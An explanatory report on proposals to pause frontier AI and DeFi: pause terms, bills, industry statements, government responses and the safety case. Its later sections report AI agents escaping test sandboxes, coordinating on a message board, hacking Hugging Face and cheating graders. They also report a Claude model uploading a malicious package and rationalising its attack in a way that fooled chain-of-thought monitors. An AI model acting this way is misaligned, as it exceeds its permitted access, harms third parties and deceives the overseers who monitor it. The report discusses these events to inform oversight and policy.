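# Calls to pause AI and decentralised finance, and whether a pause could be enforced

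## What would a pause on AI and DeFi stop?

A pause on artificial intelligence (AI) would temporarily stop some part of building, releasing or using AI systems. People who ask for one usually mean a pause on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Decentralised finance (DeFi) is lending, trading and other financial services that programs carry out in place of banks and brokers. These programs run on a blockchain, a transaction record that many computers keep and no single party can normally alter. Critics of DeFi have asked for limits, bans and, once, a formal moratorium.

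A pause on either technology could apply at several stages between initial coding and everyday use. The stage would affect who has to comply and how likely they are to do so.

### How developers make and release a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run that data through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units with adjustable connections. The strengths of the connections are the model's weights, and an algorithm adjusts them when the network makes mistakes. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network learns the patterns in the data. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. "Compute" usually means these chips and the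 processing capacity they supply. A training run is the computation that produces a model, as distinct from running the finished model.

Post-training needs less compute but a good deal of human labour. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. They test and retrain the model until it meets their specification. Then they build a product around it, with a chat window, filters for harmful content and perhaps a web browser. A model with tools like these and software that lets it plan becomes an AI agent, which acts towards a goal with little human supervision. The company deploys the finished product for its own use or releases it to customers and the public, then monitors and updates it.

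The stages overlap, so "stop training" is a less exact instruction than it sounds. According to the same report, capability gains in 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, not just from larger models. A rule that stopped only the biggest pre-training runs would still allow both.

A pause can be partial, as OpenAI's was in 2026. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and safety research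 had priority in the move to more secure computing environments.

In September an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the company's public API kept running, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

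A pause on release, by contrast, keeps a new model from the public but may let the company go on training it and using it in-house. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a model that reaches "High" capability stays unreleased until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks, and one that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A pause on release alone could therefore leave the strongest models in use inside the companies that built them, with very little visible to outsiders.

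Whether a pause can stop a model also depends on how the developer releases it. A company that keeps the weights private and serves the model over the internet can withdraw it, but once a developer publishes the weights for download, nobody can recall the copies. A pause on these open-weight models therefore has to come before publication.

### How a DeFi protocol works, and one loan

DeFi is built from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move assets according to rules in their code. A set of smart contracts that together provide one service is a protocol. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Decentralized Finance (Defi)* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, a developer writes the code and publishes it to an address on a blockchain, most often Ethereum. The developer needs the software, the know-how and enough cryptocurrency for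 a transaction fee, but no charter or approval. Users then reach the contract through a wallet, which is software that holds their cryptocurrency, and often through a website, though the contract can work without one.

A simplified loan, with round figures and interest left out, shows how the parts work together. A lender deposits 10,000 USDC in a lending protocol. USDC is a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold a fixed value, in this case one US dollar. In return, the contract issues tokens that serve as a receipt. A borrower owns ether, the currency of Ethereum, and wants dollars without selling it. The protocol requires no name, income or credit history from the borrower, only collateral worth more than the loan. The borrower deposits 5 ether, worth $2,000 each, and withdraws 7,000 USDC. The loan is now 70% of the collateral's value, and the contract's limit is, say, 80%.

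The dollar price of ether comes from outside the blockchain, so the contract depends on an oracle, a service that fetches, checks and passes on outside data. Suppose ether drops to $1,700. The collateral is now worth $8,500, and the ratio is 7,000 ÷ 8,500, or about 82%, which is over the limit. Traders known as keepers watch for loans that cross it. One of them repays 3,500 USDC of the debt and takes ether worth that sum plus a fee of perhaps 5%, or $3,675 in all. The borrower now owes 3,500 USDC against $4,825 of collateral, a ratio of about 73%. This restores the lender's protection without involving a loan officer.

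If a pause froze the whole contract after the price fell but before the keeper acted, the lender would be exposed to any further fall. If it stopped only new deposits and new loans, the existing loan could continue as normal.

Decentralised exchanges also run without staff. Many hold a pool of two tokens and set the price by a formula, so nobody has to quote one. The formula is *x* × *y* = *k*, where *x* and *y* are the quantities in the pool and *k* stays constant. With 100 ether and 200,000 USDC in the pool, *k* is 20 million. A trader who removes one ether must leave 20,000,000 ÷ 99, or about 202,020 USDC, in the pool, and so pays about 2,020 USDC before fees. The next ether costs about 2,061 USDC because the pool now holds less ether and more USDC.

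Because the code is open, developers build protocols on top of other protocols. The lender's receipt tokens, for example, can be deposited in another protocol. The World Economic Forum's *Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Policy-Maker Toolkit* (2021) describes a case in which a stablecoin underlies a derivative, the derivative serves as collateral for a loan, and an insurance contract covers the loan. Stopping the contract at the bottom of such a stack disrupts everything above it.

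According to the Congressional Research Service, most smart contracts cannot be changed after publication, but developers can write in an exception. An admin key is a credential that lets its holder change or halt a contract if the code allows it. The World Economic Forum described some protocols that their developers control directly and others where a group of designated signers must act together. In the most decentralised protocols, holders of a tradeable token vote on changes and the blockchain carries out the result. Developers often promise to move from direct control to token votes as a protocol matures. In 2021 the Forum could find few if any protocols that had completed the move, and some votes at major services had failed because too few token holders voted.

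DeFi holds a lot of money for an industry with so few gatekeepers, though little compared with conventional finance. According to the Congressional Research Service, DeFi protocols held about $98 billion in March 2026, down from a peak of nearly $180 billion in late 2021. Lending protocols held about $54 billion of the March 2026 total, and the largest, Aave, held half of that. People move money in and out of DeFi through exchanges and payment firms, known as on-ramps and off-ramps, where they trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Regulators can find these firms, which usually have to identify their customers.

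### Pause, moratorium and ban

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to a defined activity, with a date or condition for lifting it, which a ban lacks. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee described a moratorium as time to gather information and decide which guardrails should apply if it ends (openparliament.ca).

In a Senate speech on 1 December 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders called for legislation to pause advanced AI and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the pause would last until new safeguards are in place. Its length would therefore depend largely on who decides which safeguards are enough.

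Sanders also declared AI a national emergency, but the declaration bound nobody because only the president has the power to make one, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. A binding pause needs a law, or some other obligation with a penalty behind it. OpenAI's stops in August and September were voluntary, because the company chose what to halt and when to restart. Its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) makes a similar distinction between practices that align with legal requirements in California and the European Union and internal practices that go further than the law. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice of its own safety group, but it has no such power over legal requirements.

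### Five targets, and who would have to comply

| Target of the pause | What would stop | What could carry on | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Large training runs, with or without post-training | Use of finished models | A few companies with very large data centres |
| AI release | New models reaching customers or the public | Training and in-house use | Frontier developers, and anyone about to publish weights |
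| AI agents' access to money | Agents holding wallets or making payments | Other work by agents | Companies that deploy agents, payment and wallet firms, and individuals who run agents themselves |
| New smart contracts | Publication of new DeFi code | Every contract already on a blockchain | Anyone with a computer and a little cryptocurrency |
| Existing smart contracts | Deposits, loans and trades in running protocols | Writing and testing of new code | Holders of admin keys where there are any, otherwise nobody in particular |

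Frontier training involves the fewest organisations, so a pause with a high threshold would bind only a handful of companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few organisations can bring together the money, chips and specialists. A pause on capable models in general would have to bind a much larger and more scattered group of developers. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, describes a model with 72 billion parameters (roughly, weights) that more than 70 independent operators trained together in early 2026. It matched commercially deployed open-weight models on standard tests. Developers can also train a small model cheaply on the outputs of a stronger one, though this method cannot by itself surpass the strongest model.

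How well a pause would work on AI agents that handle money depends largely on who deployed them. Wu notes that existing regulation can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys. A pause would be harder to enforce on an agent from an anonymous developer that runs on computers no single firm controls and deals with financial services around the world. Blockchain payments can't be reversed, so an order to stop the agent would not undo transfers it had already made.

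A pause on new smart contracts would face a simpler problem, which is that the government would not know whom to notify. The number of DeFi applications rose from 8 to more than 200 in 2020, by the World Economic Forum's count. Only a "small number" of DeFi entities have registered with US federal regulators, according to a Treasury assessment cited by the Congressional Research Service.

A running contract is even harder to stop, because an order has to reach a person. The original developer may have kept no power over the code, users appear only as wallet addresses, and the people who approve transactions on the blockchain are many and mostly unconnected. A contract does nothing if nobody uses it, but a boycott would need the consent of the people who have money in the protocol. If there is an admin key, however, the person or small group holding it can receive the order and carry it out.

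Campaigners have mostly pressed for limits on AI and DeFi separately, but officials sometimes discuss the two together. In May 2024 Kristin Johnson, a commissioner at the US derivatives regulator, proposed heavier penalties to deal with AI in financial markets, including DeFi, according to The Block's *CFTC Commissioner Johnson proposes AI recommendations, looping in DeFi* (2024). In September 2026 US lawmakers discussed AI agents and stablecoins together. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) framed the question as who sent the agent and who is responsible for it when money moves. Neither discussion centred on a pause, and prominent calls to pause AI and DeFi together are hard to find.

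## Who has called for an AI pause, and on what terms?

Campaigners, members of Congress, more than a thousand employees of AI companies and the head of one of those companies have all asked for AI to slow down or stop, but on different terms. Some want an immediate halt, some a ban on superintelligence, and some a pause that starts only once rival companies and countries agree to it. The employees are asking only for the means to stop later.

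### The six-month letter of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The signatories set no test for when training could resume, but wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable.

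A few days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the request as a pause only on training models "larger than GPT-4", which would leave other AI research and existing products alone. But a larger model is not always more powerful. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter had no definition of a model's power and no method of verification. The missing definition would matter more today because much of developers' progress comes from post-training.

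Musk, Wozniak and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign the letter calling for a moratorium, which has since gathered 31,810 signatures. According to Kahn, the computer scientist Andrew Ng replied that only governments could enforce a moratorium and that doing so would be terrible policy. The academics Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan thought the letter fed the hype about AI.

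No laboratory paused in response, and no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories wanted as a fallback. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the idea "made little sense back then". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so the extra time would have helped little.

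### Prohibiting superintelligence

By the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute was focusing on superintelligence, where AI development might end up. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter.

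The statement's "prohibition" is a moratorium of unknown length, because it could be lifted once there was scientific consensus and public support. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists would make a consensus, who would count them or how the public would express its support. Companies could carry on training as long as they stayed short of superintelligence, but the statement doesn't define the point at which they would have to stop.

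*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) repeats the demand in almost the same words. Its unusual mix of backers includes the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and campaign groups such as Pause AI and ControlAI. The text, which the campaign group Ekō reproduces in *Say No To Reckless AI*, also rules out AI designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Those rules could restrict AI well before anyone built a superintelligence.

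Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should legislate without waiting for "another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026). Miotti published it on 23 September, two months after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

### Bernie Sanders's bills

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to get a pause through Congress, and his demands grew during 2026. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt AI data centres. The federal moratorium would start immediately and last until national safeguards were in place, according to his office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The safeguards would have to ensure that AI was safe and effective, that workers shared in the economic gains, and that AI did not raise electricity prices or harm communities and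 the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without similar safeguards.

A moratorium on data centres would affect training only indirectly. Ocasio-Cortez described the aim as stopping their expansion, so a company could presumably keep training in its existing data centres and would run short of capacity only as its plans grew. The conditions for lifting the moratorium also go well beyond AI safety, so it could continue because of electricity bills even if researchers proved every model safe.

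In August Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their own safety pledges and demanding that they pause development. He warned that the Senate would act if they did not, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*.

In *Pause AI Development NOW*, published on 3 September, Sanders (2026) broadened his demands to an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He opened with messages investigators had recovered from the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents urged each other to make sacrifices for the "collective". His planned legislation would also direct the US government to work to prevent superintelligence in other countries.

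The essay gives no threshold for "advanced AI" and no length for the pause. Sanders describes superintelligence as an artificial mind smarter than any human and capable of operating beyond human control. If a law used that definition, a company could easily defend itself by insisting that its model was still under control.

Sanders has since sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Giella, but on 1 December he was still asking other senators to help him pass a pause and a ban. Neither that bill nor the data-centre moratorium is law.

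Opponents of data centres have done better locally. More than 100 communities had moratoriums by March, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, and Giella reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in November's elections. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own area. But people can oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, so these results are weaker evidence of support for pausing AI itself.

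### Pausing if others do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, sets out the conditions under which the company would expect to stop frontier development. The paper mostly describes how much of Anthropic's work its Claude models now do. In May they wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. If the trend continues, the company argues, AI systems could eventually design and build their own successors with little human input, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic does not regard this as inevitable, but it thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

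Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. If the means of verification existed, Anthropic "expects" that it would slow down or pause when other frontier developers verifiably did so.

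This is closer to an offer to join a global pause than a call for one, although some coverage treated it as a call. The company's research institute also promised to help work out how to verify a pause. Anthropic left what would trigger the pause, what would allow it to be lifted and who would adjudicate to be settled with others.

Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company had filed for a stock-market listing the week before. In February it had dropped a pledge never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said at the time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic could have kept that pledge on its own, whereas the June conditions depend on its rivals.

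The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a more specific plan in July. It would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Companies in several countries would keep improving AI, but slowly, and would disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work.

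The plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. Both had worked on *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI development could go badly wrong. Vice President JD Vance read the forecast. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy even to people who probably wouldn't listen.

### Asking for the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. In it, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They proposed no date, trigger or speed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,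 OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The letter had 1,171 signatures at first and more than 1,200 within about a day. Mowshowitz's AI newsletter article *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early breakdown of 546 people at Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google (about 2%). Elon Musk's xAI was the only notable absence.

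OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This may be one reason a company could sign it without changing any plans.

The wording also brought together people who want different things. Mowshowitz quotes Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee who thought the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and a colleague posting as viemccoy, who was "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longstanding critic of the race to build superintelligence, accused the drafters of "softpedaling" a threat to civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed but defended the choice, arguing that people who disagree about the danger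 can still agree to prepare for it.

In September Amodei went further than the statement he had signed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had changed his mind because AI was playing a growing role in building the next generation of AI, and because of the Hugging Face hack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

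Amodei was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
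3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and has since begun working with them. Amodei hoped that slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk responded "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing development. OpenAI paused later that month following its own security lapse, not an agreement with its rivals.

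In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He proposed legislation including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His rejection of a pause is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June position that the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world, unless he meant only a pause under present conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed some of the legislative ideas but called the safety standard that Anthropic is setting for the industry "woefully inadequate".

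### The terms compared

Most campaigners outside the industry want a stop that begins immediately or as soon as a law passes. Proposals from inside the industry depend on agreement first, and none specifies what event would trigger a general slowdown. Any company can therefore support pacing in principle and still deny that the time for it has come.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would have to comply | What would start it | What would end it |
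|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | Immediate start, by government order if necessary | At least six months, with no test for restarting |
| Statement on Superintelligence, autumn 2025 | Development of superintelligence | All developers | A prohibition | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support |
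| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Expansion of AI data centres, and some exports | Data-centre builders and exporters in the United States | Passage of the bill | Safeguards on safety, workers, energy and the environment |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, in whole or part | Laboratories at or near the frontier in several countries | A verifiable agreement, trigger undecided | Undecided |
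| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Rapid or secret progress towards superintelligence | The United States and China, and ideally all major powers | An international deal | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| Sanders, September 2026 | Advanced AI development, and superintelligence permanently | US developers, then other countries | Passage of a law | No condition given for the pause, and the ban is permanent |
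| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing outright, but progress would slow | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then other countries | Evaluators already at work, with limits to follow by agreement | No end date |

### How governments responded

State lawmakers were among the first officials to call for pacing AI development. In an early September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on the frontier laboratories to work together to prevent a catastrophe, including by pacing development. They described the recent behaviour of AI agents as a "warning shot".

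The subject reached the UN General Assembly in the week of 21 September. Aguirre (2026) outlines the events in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute. On the Monday, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and leaders including France's Emmanuel Macron and Finland's Alexander Stubb pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

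None of this amounted to a pause, because a country can insist on human control or pacing without telling any company to stop a training run. Aguirre, the institute's president, welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to license AI developers, make them liable for harm and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. The institute's demand for a halt now covers a kind of research, rather than any model above a certain level of power, as it did in 2023.

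Trump offered the companies a voluntary arrangement instead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, because the accord encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt measures similar to his embedded evaluators.

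The plan for a verified slowdown with China fared worse. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. The White House still took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could help the two governments deal with an accident, but it would not oblige either to slow down.

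By early December 2026 no government had imposed a general pause on frontier training, and the US government had not taken up the international effort the company employees wanted. But it had already shown that it could restrict individual models. Nolan reported that in the two months before the employees published their statement, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the administration forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those orders applied to access and release, so they did not require either company to stop training.

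## Would pausing frontier AI make people safer?

The people who want AI to pause disagree about the terms, but most of them rely on some version of the same argument. It has four premises:

1. AI models are gaining capability faster than researchers are learning to monitor them and to align them, which means getting them to try to do what people would want.
2. AI now speeds up AI research, so the gap could widen quickly.
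3. A mistake with a sufficiently capable AI could be impossible to undo.
4. Developers and governments would use the extra time to close the gap.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety work takes time, and that if developers have too little of it before each new generation of AI, one of those generations could destroy humanity. He writes that if someone accepts this as realistic but still rejects any slowdown, their policy for those cases amounts to "our plan is to die". Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Most of the essay is about how a real pause could fail or backfire.

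### Have models outrun the means of controlling them?

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He describes two main ways to align a model, both with known weaknesses. Developers can reward good behaviour while the model learns to complete tasks, but that behaviour may not carry over to situations that training didn't cover. They can also train the model on text that encourages good behaviour, but later training towards very difficult goals can undo this, because under pressure the model may learn to adjust its good-sounding reasoning to suit those goals.

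OpenAI checks whether alignment has worked mainly by reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. It rewards the answer and tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Pachocki thinks this check is getting weaker. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

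The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known failure so far. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills in environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. The agents got round both restrictions. Those that got stuck asked for help on an improvised message board, and some searched other companies' systems for answers. Tech Times' *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) cites independent testers who counted about 1,200 agents on the board and 70,000 messages in a week. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

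Ninety-three per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents had already found the answer by cheating, but carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check their method. Some recognised that the attack was unethical and refused to join in.

A sceptic can fairly reply that OpenAI could have prevented much of this without a pause. It had not applied its usual customer safeguards or its chain-of-thought monitors to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this estimate may be too favourable because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. Staff had also seen agents using the message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed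 or failed to act on several such signs. So the incident is good evidence that the models were poorly aligned, but weaker evidence that nobody could have monitored them.

Anthropic's evidence on monitoring is more troubling. In September Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

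Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic had largely accepted that the model believed this. The company later reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. A monitor that reads chains of thought would have missed the attack because it also accepted the model's reasoning.

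Newer models do better. In a simulated version of one of these tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Claude did not work with other agents or try to hide what it had done in any of the four incidents, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But the company's checks before release had not revealed a problem this serious. A misconfiguration also cannot explain everything, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions.

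Both companies therefore report better alignment alongside serious failures. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no common scale for comparing that improvement with the growth in capability, so the claim that capability is growing "faster" is a judgement. There is better support for the narrower claim that developers can't yet reliably predict how a more capable model will behave when a task goes wrong.

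### Is AI about to take over AI research?

Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. On the day the essay came out, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Anthropic's June paper reported that its models already write most of the company's code.

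Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt that AI progress is about to accelerate sharply. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated the question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (2026). They disagreed most about a "software-only singularity", in which the number of chips stays fixed but AIs find ways to use them more efficiently, which produces better AIs, and the loop repeats until years of progress take months. Erdil sees a 10–20% chance of this within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

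Pachocki's essay partly supports Erdil. He writes that important advances in algorithms tend to go with access to compute, so a laboratory with a million AI researchers might still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, but he has long argued that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. One of his readers, who uses AI at work every day, saw no sign of the progress he described.

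These doubts weaken the case for stopping now more than the case for preparing to stop. Even a 10% chance of an uncontrolled acceleration within three years would be a serious risk, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan for it.

### Could a mistake be permanent?

Engineers often learn from failures by finding out what went wrong and changing the design. This stops working if a failure leaves nobody able to make the change.

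Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that point could be close. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said as a private citizen that there was a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as saying that going ahead at full speed carries a 50% chance of disaster. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios. He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence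 arrives soon.

These figures are expert judgements about different events over different periods, and no experiment can confirm them in advance. The 2026 incidents don't settle the matter either. OpenAI and Anthropic regained control, notified the victims and published their findings, so a model that breaks out today can still be stopped. This offers little assurance about much more capable models, which might be able to predict the response.

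Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how AIs would treat people once AIs far outnumbered them, and whether the general niceness of today's models is a good guide to that. Anthropic's incidents give some reason for caution. The company thinks reckless behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but the same family of models acted recklessly when a difficult task seemed to require it.

Some people discount all warnings from inside the industry. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, noted that technology companies often say one thing in public while their lobbyists work for the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits in several states. That is a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, but a weaker one to dismiss Hubinger's estimate, because the estimate is unflattering to his own employer.

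### What would the time be for?

When Sanders quoted Patel in his September call for a pause, Patel replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely. "Pause to do what?" he asked, Tech Times reported. He would support a later pause, shortly before AI begins to drive its own development, to make sure the AIs involved are well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors.

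Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the American laboratories could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. This security work has a recognisable end and doesn't depend on a scientific breakthrough.

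Alignment research is more open-ended. Carlsmith regards human alignment researchers as too scarce and slow for the harder versions of the problem, and puts more hope in AI that can do the research safely. If that is right, a pause would have to leave researchers with enough compute and with models good enough to help. Some evidence suggests that a few months of alignment research can be useful. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced the biased reasoning that had contributed to its incidents.

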